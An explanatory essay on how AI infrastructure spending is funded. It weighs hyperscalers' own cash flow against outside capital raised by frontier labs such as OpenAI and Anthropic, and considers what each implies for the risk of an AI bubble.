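# Own Money or Outside Capital: How AI Investment Is Funded and What That Implies for Bubble Risk

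## Who spends on AI and where the money can come from

Training and running large artificial intelligence (AI) models requires data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips with the power supply and cooling they need. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft do much of the building. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) puts their combined expected capital expenditure for 2026 at more than $700 billion. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. All four firms were large and profitable before the AI boom began.

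Some argue that most AI investment is existing cash that established firms have redirected, so a fall in sentiment would do limited damage. Others argue that the companies building the most advanced models need far more money than those firms can supply, so the boom depends on new investors and lenders. A third view is that companies can over-invest their own money as easily as money raised from others.

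### One dollar through the chain

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a frontier lab, a company whose main business is building the most capable AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is another. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, and about 80% of that came from businesses that pay according to use, for example to have Claude write code, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, citing the prospectus for the company's sale of shares to the public. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion of it on computing power, or about 48 cents of each dollar it took in, according to figures in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

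Those 48 cents go to cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out the machines in them. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has also signed deals with SpaceX since May 2026. Bahure's *The economics of the AI boom* lists OpenAI's large promises to Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The four established firms and Oracle are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres worldwide, though Oracle has much weaker cash flow than the rest. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as Lambda and Nscale, that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out.

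A lab cannot easily reduce this payment. Herrera reported that Anthropic owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033 whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

The cloud provider in turn buys chips. Microsoft's capex in the quarter to September 2026 was $45.2 billion, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said about three quarters of it went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). The biggest seller of AI chips is Nvidia, which reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, a profit of about 56 cents per dollar of revenue. Some of the money goes elsewhere, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and AMD sells a competing product.

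Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers in that quarter and $47.5 billion, or 44% of the total, to neoclouds, labs, industrial companies and other businesses, according to company figures set out in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). The second group is too mixed to serve as a measure of dependence on borrowed money, but Tunguz, a venture capitalist, points out that the neoclouds in it lack the hyperscalers' cash flows.

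Rough arithmetic gives an upper limit for what reaches the end of the chain. A common rule of thumb is that the building makes up a quarter of a data centre's cost and the equipment three quarters, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. If the cloud provider spent all 48 cents on a new data centre, 36 cents would go on equipment, and if Nvidia supplied all of it, about 20 cents would be Nvidia's profit. The true figure is lower because the provider also pays for electricity and staff and keeps a margin.

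Meta does not fit this chain well. It earns its return on AI mainly by making its advertising more effective rather than by selling computing power, so the money for its data centres comes from advertisers.

Real payments also do not arrive in this order, because the cloud provider buys the chips first and collects rent for years afterwards. In the quarter when Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion, its cloud business, Azure, brought in about $33.2 billion. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) puts revenue at $46.0 billion for Amazon's cloud business and $30.7 billion for Google's. All three revenue figures include ordinary computing as well as AI. The gap was once much wider for the industry as a whole. Thompson (2025) cited an estimate by the investor Azeem Azhar of about $400 billion of AI data-centre spending in 2025 against about $60 billion of AI revenue. Revenue has grown very fast since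 then, but customers cannot pay for a building before they start using it, so somebody has to advance the difference. Sometimes a supplier does this by investing in a lab that then spends the money on the supplier's products, which is called circular financing.

### Ways to pay for a data centre

How much a company can pay for by itself depends first on its operating cash flow, the cash its business generates before spending on long-lived assets (capex). Free cash flow is what remains after capex, which is also how the hyperscalers define it, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic had operating cash flow of $3.93 billion and capex of $482 million in the first half of 2026, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

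The capex in that sum is tiny because Anthropic has mostly rented its machines. Rent is already deducted from operating cash flow, and the capex for the machines appears in the landlord's accounts. Two companies can therefore use identical data centres and report very different free cash flow. A firm that pays $10 billion for chips loses the cash at once but charges the cost against profit over the years it expects to use them, so it can report healthy profits while its free cash flow is negative.

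A firm can pay for AI investment from internal funds, meaning money it has earned or saved. Spending operating cash flow creates no debt and no new owners, and the firm gives up only whatever else it might have done with the money. The same is true of savings, except that a firm can spend them only once and has less to fall back on afterwards. It can also cancel share buybacks, which are purchases of its own shares that return cash to shareholders. Microsoft returned $10.2 billion through buybacks and dividends in three months, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Buybacks are easy to stop. Nvidia's board has authorised another $227.3 billion of them with no expiry date, but the company doesn't have to make them. Shareholders who dislike the change can sell their shares, but they cannot demand the cash.

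Outside capital is money a firm raises from investors or lenders. A firm that sells new shares never has to repay the buyers, but they are entitled to part of all later profits, which reduces the existing owners' portion. Aldasoro and colleagues noted that AI valuations are volatile and that firms have only narrow windows in which to sell. Only new shares raise money for the company. According to Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company receives nothing from shares that existing holders sell in the same offering.

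When Anthropic spends its cash reserve on computing power, it is spending outside capital, though money raised earlier can look like savings. The company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after a funding round that brought in $65 billion in May 2026. Investors supplied nearly all of that reserve, since Anthropic's free cash flow was only $3.45 billion in half a year.

A firm that issues a bond must pay interest on fixed dates and repay the principal at the end, however the project turns out. Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most of them maturing in more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Firms can also borrow directly from investment funds, which is known as private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues found that such loans to AI-related companies had an average length of 4.7 years and an interest rate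 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark. A company with a loan that short may have to refinance before the data centre has paid for itself.

Under a lease, the firm pays rent for a fixed term. Little cash moves on signing, so Epoch AI leaves leases out when it compares cash coming in with cash going out, but the firm still has to pay the rent. Forlini reported that Anthropic's new five-year leases for dedicated computing equipment will cost it $125.2 billion before interest. The landlord may be a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. In that case, most of the debt stays off the tenant's balance sheet.

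### When a firm needs outsiders

A hypothetical firm illustrates the limit of funding capex by reallocating operating cash flow. It earns $100 billion a year in operating cash flow, spends $40 billion on capex and $50 billion on buybacks, and saves the remaining $10 billion. It then raises capex to $90 billion, and later to $130 billion. The figures below are in billions of dollars a year.

| Stage | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Buybacks | Left over or short |
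|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Reallocating | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Beyond its own cash | 100 | 130 | −30 | 0 | −30 |

In the middle row, the firm has moved $50 billion from buybacks to data centres. It saves as much as before and owes nothing. This is budget reallocation, which can continue until capex reaches $100 billion, the firm's entire operating cash flow. At $130 billion, the firm has no buybacks left to cancel and is short $30 billion a year. Savings of $60 billion would cover the gap for two years, after which it would have to borrow, lease, sell shares or build less.

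A firm can borrow without having reached the bottom row. Suppose it raises capex to $90 billion but keeps its buybacks at $50 billion. It now has to find $40 billion and may well sell bonds, although its own cash would cover every data centre. Leasing can also hide the fact that a firm has reached the bottom row. If the firm at the last stage leased $40 billion worth of capacity instead of buying it, capex would drop back to $90 billion and free cash flow would return to plus $10 billion in the year of signing, but the firm would still owe years of rent.

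The $100 billion in operating cash flow can also change. If the new data centres add $30 billion a year to it, the gap closes. If the firm's older business weakens and operating cash flow falls to $80 billion, the same capex leaves the firm $50 billion short.

### Whose budget

The invented firm builds AI capacity, but people who say that companies pay for AI out of "existing budgets" may mean the firms that buy AI services, which is a separate claim. A builder reallocates by moving buyback money into data centres, while a buyer such as an insurer might drop a $1 million software contract, or leave some posts unfilled, and spend the money on Claude. We can't tell from the insurer's decision whether Microsoft or a neocloud had to borrow for the machines that run the model.

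The builders' budget determines whether outsiders have to put up money now. How much money comes back later depends partly on the buyers' budget, because AI revenue that only replaces other spending cannot outgrow that spending. So far the builders, the firms that produce the technology, have driven the boom. Aldasoro and colleagues contrast this with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when almost all the growth in technology investment came from firms that used the technology.

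The two budgets are also linked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and buy its models. A customer might also cut spending on Microsoft's office software to pay for another company's AI subscription, which would reduce the operating cash flow Microsoft uses to fund construction.

### What people mean by a bubble

In finance, a bubble usually means that an asset's price exceeds its intrinsic value, which is a reasonable estimate of the returns it will bring. *The AI boom is not a bubble*, a 2025 column in The Irish Times, applies this definition strictly. It argues that investors who overestimate a new technology based on limited information, or who back the wrong companies, have made an error, which is not the same as a bubble. The column accepts that a bust may come and that much of the capital may earn poor returns.

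Other people use "bubble" to mean investment that will never earn back its cost, whatever share prices do, though "over-investment" is a clearer name. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* reported on work by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, a BIS economist, who studied a contest in which companies competing for a few dominant positions commit too many resources and are then exposed if revenue disappoints. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) described technology optimists who distinguish a "good" industrial bubble of this sort from a "bad" speculative one in financial markets. Thornhill thought it very likely that both were under way.

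Andy Wu of Harvard Business School gives a definition close to this second one in Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* He describes a bubble as a large mismatch between the value people foresee in a technology and what companies currently earn from it. By this definition, a bubble is largely a matter of timing, because companies may go under when their bills come due even if the technology eventually meets every expectation.

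The third meaning is debt that borrowers cannot repay. Wu regards defaults on debt as far more disruptive than losses on shares, both for the companies and for the wider economy. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted analysts who were "less concerned" from a lender's point of view, because the large technology companies had funded their expansion from cash flow; whether their shares were overpriced was a separate question. Two months later the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected hyperscalers to keep funding much of this from operating cash flow, and about half of the total to come from external finance, mostly debt.

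Any one of these can happen without the others. If the invented firm spends $90 billion of its own cash on data centres that then stand empty, it has over-invested, but no lender loses anything. If the data centres earn good returns but investors have bid the firm's shares up to twice what those returns justify, shareholders lose money even though the data centres were a sound investment. A neocloud that has borrowed against the rent from a single lab can default while demand for AI is still growing, if that growth is slower than the lender expected.

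## The view that established firms are redirecting money they already had

In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told Reuters that the AI boom could end in a crash like the dot-com bust of 2000, but that a wider financial crisis was less likely. "This is not financed by debt," he said in the interview, which Carrier Management (2025) republished. He said that in a correction "some shareholders, some equity holders, may lose out", but the losses would not necessarily reach the banks.

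People can hold this view without believing that AI will succeed. Economists, bank analysts and columnists supplied different parts of the argument in late 2025, and the full version runs as follows:

1. The firms that do most of the spending earn large profits from businesses that existed before the AI boom.
2. They pay for data centres mainly from their own operating cash flow, some of which they used to spend on other things.
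3. They owe little compared with what they earn, so no lender can force them to sell assets when sentiment turns.
4. Any losses therefore fall on their shareholders, who can bear them.
5. The firms have good reason to keep spending even if AI creates little new value, because they are protecting the businesses they already own.

If all five claims are true, a fall in sentiment would lower share prices and might slow construction, but it would not start a chain of defaults.

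### Whose cash pays for the data centres

In *The USA could easily spend billions on AI*, Jan Frederik Slijkerman and Timothy Rahill of the Dutch bank ING expected the largest technology companies to invest more than $400 billion in 2026 and noted that operating cash flow had paid for the expansion so far. Because the firms were not taking on much new debt, the analysts thought that building too many data centres was unlikely to hurt the firms' creditors.

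Slijkerman and Rahill drew this conclusion for buyers of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. They accepted that some AI and data-centre start-ups would fail, but saw little risk "for our market" because start-ups backed by venture capital seldom issue such bonds. That reasoning offers little reassurance to a private credit fund that lends to a neocloud.

*AI growth intact despite rising debt funding*, published by the Swiss bank UBS in November 2025, estimated that 80–90% of big technology firms' planned capex still came from operating cash flow. If the same share applied to ING's $400 billion, the firms would need $40 billion to $80 billion a year from other sources. By UBS's count, Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had already sold $88 billion of bonds since September.

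UBS thought the borrowing was healthy. Most of the firms held more cash than debt. Some of the new bonds had terms of up to 40 years, so the firms would owe only interest on them in a bad year and wouldn't have to find new lenders during a panic. UBS also expected lenders to charge more as the firms borrowed more, which would discourage managers from borrowing too much. It estimated that Nvidia's recent deals with Oracle and OpenAI equaled about 5% of Nvidia's projected pretax earnings for 2026, whereas suppliers' financing of their customers had exceeded 120% on the same measure in the late 1990s.

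UBS's *Has AI capital spending become too much of a good thing?* (March 2026) gives the most direct measure of how much money the firms redirected. Hyperscalers had put about 40% of their cash flow into capex over the previous ten years and were on course to put in nearly 100% in 2026. About $60 of every $100 of cash flow had therefore moved into capex from buybacks, savings and other uses, a shift a firm can make only once.

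The rest of the increase came from growth in the cash flow itself. J.P. Morgan Asset Management attributes this growth to rising cloud revenue and productivity gains from AI, and contrasts the present boom with earlier infrastructure booms, which relied less on companies' own cash. But some of that cloud revenue comes from frontier labs that pay with investors' money. If a lab raises $10 billion from investors and spends it on rented computing power, the cloud provider records the payment as operating cash flow and can use it to build data centres. The money then belongs to the provider, but the payments would stop if investors stopped funding the lab.

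### Why a bust might not spread

The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* found that the damage from past technology bubbles depended partly on the kind of capital invested and on who bore the losses. Debt makes a crash worse because when a project fails and the borrower cannot repay, the lender seizes the assets and sells them. The sale lowers the price of similar assets, which other lenders hold as security, and those lenders then cut back on loans to borrowers who had nothing to do with the original project. If a company has paid for a failed data centre with its own cash, there is no lender to seize and sell it.

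Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, said in *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability* (2025) that the limited use of debt "may reduce the extent" to which a change in sentiment about AI would reach the economy through credit markets. He also said that the leading AI firms had established and growing earnings. By one measure, about 50 listed companies were AI-focused, compared with more than 1,000 dot-com companies at the peak of the late-1990s boom, many of which had minimal revenue. Jefferson added that some of the present enthusiasm might be hidden in private markets, since a growing number of unlisted firms described themselves as AI companies.

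The boom also looked small relative to the economy at the time. Gourinchas cited IMF data showing that AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) since 2022, compared with a 1.2% rise in investment between 1995 and 2000. According to *AI isn't in a bubble* (Edwards, 2025), Samuel Tombs and Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that AI capex had added 0.3 percentage points to US growth, and that losing all of it would not by itself cause a recession. When these estimates were made, ING expected about $400 billion of investment in 2026. The four established firms alone now expect to spend more than $700 billion, so losing that investment would reduce growth by more.

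People who hold this view disagree about what made the dot-com boom dangerous. Jeff Buchbinder of LPL Financial, whom Edwards also quoted, thought that suppliers' loans to their customers had funded much of the spending and led to the crash, whereas hyperscalers were using their own cash. Gourinchas and Jefferson both thought that dot-com firms had also used little debt. If they are right, a lack of debt does not make the AI boom safer than the dot-com boom, but it would make a bust more like the one in 2000, which was followed by a shallow US recession, than the one in 2008. That is a weaker claim than Buchbinder's, though still reassuring about banks.

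The weakest part of the argument is the claim that shareholders can bear the losses. Shareholders include households, which spend less when they feel poorer. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech-driven boom* (January 2026) estimated that US shares might be overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com boom. But the US stock market was larger relative to the economy, at 226% of annual output, up from 132% in 2001. A 10% fall in share prices would therefore have destroyed wealth equal to about 23% of a year's output, compared with 13% in 2001. In an IMF scenario that combined a moderate fall in AI shares with tighter financial conditions, global growth was 0.4% lower than in the baseline.

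Tombs and Allen similarly would be more alarmed if the fall spread beyond AI shares and the damage to household wealth and confidence led to layoffs. Gourinchas mentioned another route, in which investors become less willing to take risks of any kind and falling prices put stress on financial firms other than banks. He did not consider this a direct link. The view is therefore most persuasive as a reason not to expect a banking crisis, and gives less reason to rule out an ordinary recession.

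### Spending as insurance

In an Irish Times column first published in the Financial Times on December 29, 2025, Harding calls AI a boom, not a bubble. His main reason is that a few technology giants are doing the spending and have coldly rational motives for it. Each owns a near-monopoly, and AI threatens several of these businesses. Chatbots that answer questions compete with Google's search engine. AI-made content could change social media, which is Meta's business, and AI agents that shop for people could disrupt Amazon's.

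Harding concludes that the giants can justify "spending a fortune just as an insurance policy" for these businesses, whether or not AI creates much new value. He thinks OpenAI's valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars supports this, because the most plausible reason for it is that OpenAI could use its weekly audience of more than 800 million people to take business from the giants. If they keep spending to prevent that, demand for data centres and Nvidia chips will hold up for as long as the giants feel threatened, however well the technology turns out.

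Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said much the same in September 2025. He told an interviewer that it would be very unfortunate if Meta ended up "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars", but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly and then finding that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was possible within three years (Fortune, 2025).

*The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, contains an earlier version of the argument. It argues that a company that knew AI would be as important as the internet, and had no competitors, would build slowly, because chips and data-centre designs soon go out of date. Microsoft, Amazon and Google build fast because each has to respond to the other two, and at every round they can tell themselves that they have plenty of money. For companies that can survive large write-offs,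 overbuilding "may be perfectly rational".

### What the insurance has to achieve

Harding does not calculate what the insurance is worth, but the sum is simple. Suppose a firm owns a business worth $3 trillion and might lose all of it to AI competitors. It spends $200 billion on data centres that bring in nothing and only make that loss less likely. The spending breaks even when:

cut in the chance of loss × value of the business = cost

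To break even, the spending must lower the chance of losing the business by 200 ÷ 3,000, or about 6.7 percentage points. A drop from 20% to 13% would be worth the money. If the chance started at 5%, even eliminating it would not justify the spending.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The values for Alphabet and Meta below are the market values that Harding used.

| Case | Cost ($bn) | Value at risk ($bn) | Break-even cut in the chance of loss |
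|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 200 | 3,000 | 6.7 points |
| AI threatens only half the business | 200 | 1,500 | 13.3 points |
| AI revenue recovers half the cost | 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 points |
| The firm spends $200 billion a year for five years | 1,000 | 3,000 | 33.3 points |
| Alphabet misspends $200 billion | 200 | 3,800 | 5.3 points |
| Meta misspends $200 billion | 200 | 1,700 | 11.8 points |
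| Meta misspends $600 billion | 600 | 1,700 | 35.3 points |

The last row is an extreme case. Meta has committed at least $600 billion to US data centres and infrastructure through 2028, but that sum includes ordinary business operations and new staff, according to another Fortune article (2025). Zuckerberg was not suggesting that Meta might waste all of it.

The five-year case matters more because insurance premiums recur. The four established firms expect to spend an average of more than $175 billion each in 2026. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, and much of the rest will earn revenue. Even so, $200 billion is closer to the cost of one year's insurance than to the total cost. A business worth $3 trillion can easily justify one payment of that size, but five in a row make sense only if the firm thinks it faces a very serious threat, or if the data centres earn back a good part of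 their cost.

The firms are most likely to waste what they spend on this insurance if AI disappoints, but in that case their old businesses are safe. Meta, for example, would have lost $200 billion but kept its advertising revenue. The worst outcome is that AI succeeds but the firm has built the wrong thing, because it then loses both the money and the business.

*Harding completely misses the point* (2025), a blog post, makes this objection. It argues that other techniques could make today's AI infrastructure irrelevant, which would leave the firms with nothing to insure. It says nobody is claiming that Meta will collapse if it loses hundreds of billions of dollars, but that financial markets could, and that Meta itself might eventually disappear. In the calculation, the same spending reduces a firm's risk by less if there is a real chance that the data centres become obsolete, or if every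 competitor buys the same protection.

The insurance argument justifies the spending better than it justifies share prices. Spending on AI as insurance protects the profits a firm already earns but doesn't add to them. Harding considered Alphabet's and Meta's shares "optimistic, but not euphoric" at 25 to 30 times annual earnings. If investors are paying those prices because they expect AI to increase profits, they could still lose a lot of money, even if the firm's spending was a sensible defence.

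### Wu's account supports half of the view

Andy Wu, a Harvard Business School professor, told the Harvard Gazette that big technology firms are "largely insulated" from an AI bust. At the time, Microsoft mostly left model building to OpenAI, Amazon was willing to run anybody's models, and Meta had spent billions on a model that it gave away. Wu infers that these companies don't regard AI models as much of a business in themselves and plan to profit from products around them. If AI growth slowed, Amazon, Microsoft and Google might earn less from cloud computing than they would like, but they have plenty of other customers and would not be in financial distress. Google fits the pattern less well because it develops its own leading model, Gemini.

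In the same interview, Wu names the model builders and the neoclouds as the companies most exposed if AI falters, because they depend entirely on AI growing along a particular path. OpenAI had promised contracts worth $100 billion to several suppliers, but its revenue was far too small to pay for them. The suppliers had used those promises to raise money for data centres. Wu expects several of them to be in financial trouble if OpenAI's revenue grows too slowly, which could happen even if AI as a whole grows fast.

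Wu's account supports the claim that the established firms would survive, but not the conclusion that a fall in sentiment would do limited damage. Microsoft was safer because it left model-building to OpenAI, so OpenAI and its investors took on risk that Microsoft would otherwise have carried. As the established firms pass more of this risk to labs and neoclouds, their own strength becomes a poorer guide to the strength of the whole boom. Hyperscalers buy little more than half of Nvidia's data-centre products. The argument about established firms does not cover the other buyers, although some are industrial companies with plenty of cash.

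### Which claims later data could overturn

The claims that established firms pay from their own cash flow and have little debt are about 2023 to 2025, and several of the people who made them expected change. UBS wrote that most of the money "still" came from operating cash flow, and Jefferson warned that a change in sentiment could cause larger losses if AI firms borrowed more. In January 2026, the IMF wrote that debt financing was becoming more common. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that by October the IMF was warning of growing risks from debt, including AI-related borrowing.

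UBS also changed its own forecast. In *Capex taper tantrum*, Bolliger (2026) expected the hyperscalers' capex to exceed their operating cash flow as early as the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's fitted trend lines for capex and operating cash flow cross in the same quarter. Stratechery's mid-2026 article *Nvidia's Risky Business* describes Microsoft as the only hyperscaler that can still say it does not fund its capex with debt.

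Later data could also show that the firms' older businesses have become less profitable, though this would probably take longer, since advertising or cloud revenue would have to shrink. The claim that only shareholders would lose money holds only if the firms have not borrowed heavily, because lenders to a heavily indebted firm can lose money too.

Harding's claim about motives does not depend on the cash-flow record, because a firm that fears for a $3 trillion business has the same reason to build whether it pays from revenue or sells bonds. This is a problem for the rest of the argument, since a firm that feels it must keep up with its competitors won't necessarily stop when its own cash runs out. Someone who accepts the insurance argument should expect the established firms to borrow if the threat lasts long enough.

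Some commentators acknowledge the borrowing but expect it to do little harm. In a paper for a European Central Bank forum, Slok (2026) found that AI-related companies had issued $140 billion of investment-grade bonds, almost as much as the $146 billion from all other companies. He wrote that the hyperscalers' share of this borrowing "is not speculative", because strong and diversified cash flows back it. In October 2026, as fears about AI debt rose, Albergotti (2026) still argued in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* that money would not be what derailed AI.

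Slok argues that the firms can repay the money they use, rather than that it is their own. That is enough to reassure someone who already holds Alphabet's bonds, but it is less reassuring about the boom, because a firm that can repay its old bonds can still have to stop building if nobody wants to buy its new ones.

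## The view that frontier labs need far more than established firms can supply

Even if established firms have plenty of cash, the boom may still depend on outside capital, because OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend so much. In the mildest version of this view, reported in Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, some analysts suspect that OpenAI could run short of money because it may have to borrow, while Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay from cash flow. Fortune (2025) went further in late November, reporting that AI companies and many data-centre operators earned nowhere near enough to cover the cost of construction. HSBC had just estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030.

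Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that the labs' computing power can keep growing at its recent pace for only a few more years unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Of these sources, it comes closest to saying that no existing group of companies could pay. HSBC comes closest to making a claim that can be checked against a lab's accounts. None of the sources claims that the labs need ten times what established firms can supply.

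### What the labs earn and lose

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $6.7 billion in the second, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, and an operating loss differs from cash spent, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

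In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, at about $50 billion. That was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second (AsiaOne, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering*, 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nearly all of its $23.3 billion net loss came from non-operating items, including changes in the value of bonds that convert into Anthropic shares. The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

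OpenAI needs outside money because its costs are about twice its revenue. Anthropic roughly breaks even, and needs money mainly for computing capacity it has promised to pay for. Tully reported that Anthropic has started to buy chips for some data centres that other companies operate, instead of renting everything. Its low capex so far is therefore a poor guide to what it will spend.

### Who has put up the money

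By September 2026, OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion from about 230 investors, and Anthropic more than $130 billion from about 300. These totals come from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, and appear in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*. Facebook had raised $2.4 billion before it went public in 2012, and Uber about $20 billion before it went public in 2019.

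Most venture capital firms could not make investments as large as the labs wanted. In 2024 Menlo Ventures got around this by pooling money from many small investors into a single $750 million fund that bought Anthropic shares. Two years later, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round led by four investment firms.

*Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon is the only established firm among the three. Amazon and Nvidia also sell to OpenAI, so their investments are partly circular financing.

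Anthropic then went public. On November 18, 2026, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.31 billion in total, the largest initial public offering on record. It had first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The shares began trading the next day and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic may have received less than $81 billion, because existing shareholders could sell in the same offering.

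Anthropic also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to Google, Nvidia and five other large technology companies, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion* (2026).

OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027 and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). In October it was reportedly close to completing a $30 billion round to fund it until then (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*).

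These deals are good evidence that the labs depend on new investors. They don't prove that established firms could not have paid, because a lab may prefer many small shareholders to one powerful one. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The November sale took place during a bad month for AI shares, but investors still sought several times as many shares as were on offer, so outside money was available, at least to the lab with the stronger finances.

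### What the labs have promised to pay

Estimates of the labs' commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because they cover different years and different kinds of contract. For OpenAI, Bahure (2026), in *Who is paying for AI?*, added up promises to suppliers over about ten years and got $1.15 trillion. Broadcom accounts for $350 billion of this, Oracle for $300 billion and Microsoft for $250 billion. Bahure lists Amazon among the smaller suppliers, but OpenAI's contract with Amazon has since grown to $138 billion over eight years, according to 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*

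OpenAI has also revised its own plans upward, from a $600bn target it gave investors in February to $856bn in a presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Part of the increase may come from a wider definition, since the February figure covered computing power and the July figure covered "computing power and infrastructure".

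| Lab | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | Energy and computing commitments, as of November 2025 | Fortune |
| OpenAI | $1.15 trillion | Promises to suppliers over about ten years | Bahure |
| OpenAI | $600 billion | Computing target to 2030, set in February 2026 | Stan |
| OpenAI | $750 billion | Computing forecast to 2030, reported in July 2026 | 鲍 and 张 |
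| OpenAI | $856 billion | Computing and infrastructure, 2026–2030, July presentation | Stan |
| Anthropic | $475 billion | Minimum for cloud computing | Kahn |
| Anthropic | $630 billion | Seven contracts for services and equipment | Tully |
| Anthropic | Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing plus chip leases | Kahn |
| Anthropic | Nearly $900 billion | Computing commitments, as of November 2026 | AsiaOne |

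Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, which may be the most important figure for the company. In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of sales under contract that it had not yet delivered, according to Kahn.

### How large OpenAI's gap is

In its November 2025 estimate, HSBC assumed that OpenAI's revenue would exceed $213 billion a year by 2030 and that its cloud and infrastructure costs from late 2025 to 2030 would total $792 billion, including $620 billion in data-centre rent (investingLive, 2025).

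Techzine lists the other parts of the sum: free cash flow of about $282 billion, $26 billion from Nvidia's commitments and the sale of AMD shares, $24 billion of unused loans and share facilities, and $17.5 billion in cash. Techzine treats the $282 billion as money OpenAI will have available. But in that case all the sources together come to $349.5 billion, and the gap against $792 billion would be more than $440 billion. The figures fit much better if OpenAI's free cash flow is minus $282 billion, meaning that it spends that much more than it takes in:

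282 − 26 − 24 − 17.5 = $214.5 billion

That is close to HSBC's $207 billion and agrees with Fortune (2025), which says OpenAI's cumulative free cash flow will still be negative in 2030.

OpenAI's own forecast is almost the same. Its July presentation showed negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, a smaller shortfall than the $305 billion OpenAI had projected in May. The forecast assumes more optimistic revenue, which rises from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or roughly 77% a year. If OpenAI earned only what HSBC expected but still spent $856 billion on computing, the gap would be much larger.

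OpenAI has already covered $127.5 billion of the $278 billion through the February round and the $17.5 billion in cash that HSBC counted. That leaves about $150 billion, or $120 billion if the $30 billion round goes through. This assumes that investors pay everything they promised in February and that the forecast is accurate. Earlier forecasts have not been very accurate. In March, Rolfes cited a projection that OpenAI would use up about $14 billion of cash in 2026. Its adjusted operating losses in the second and third quarters alone came to $21 billion, although losses and cash are different measures.

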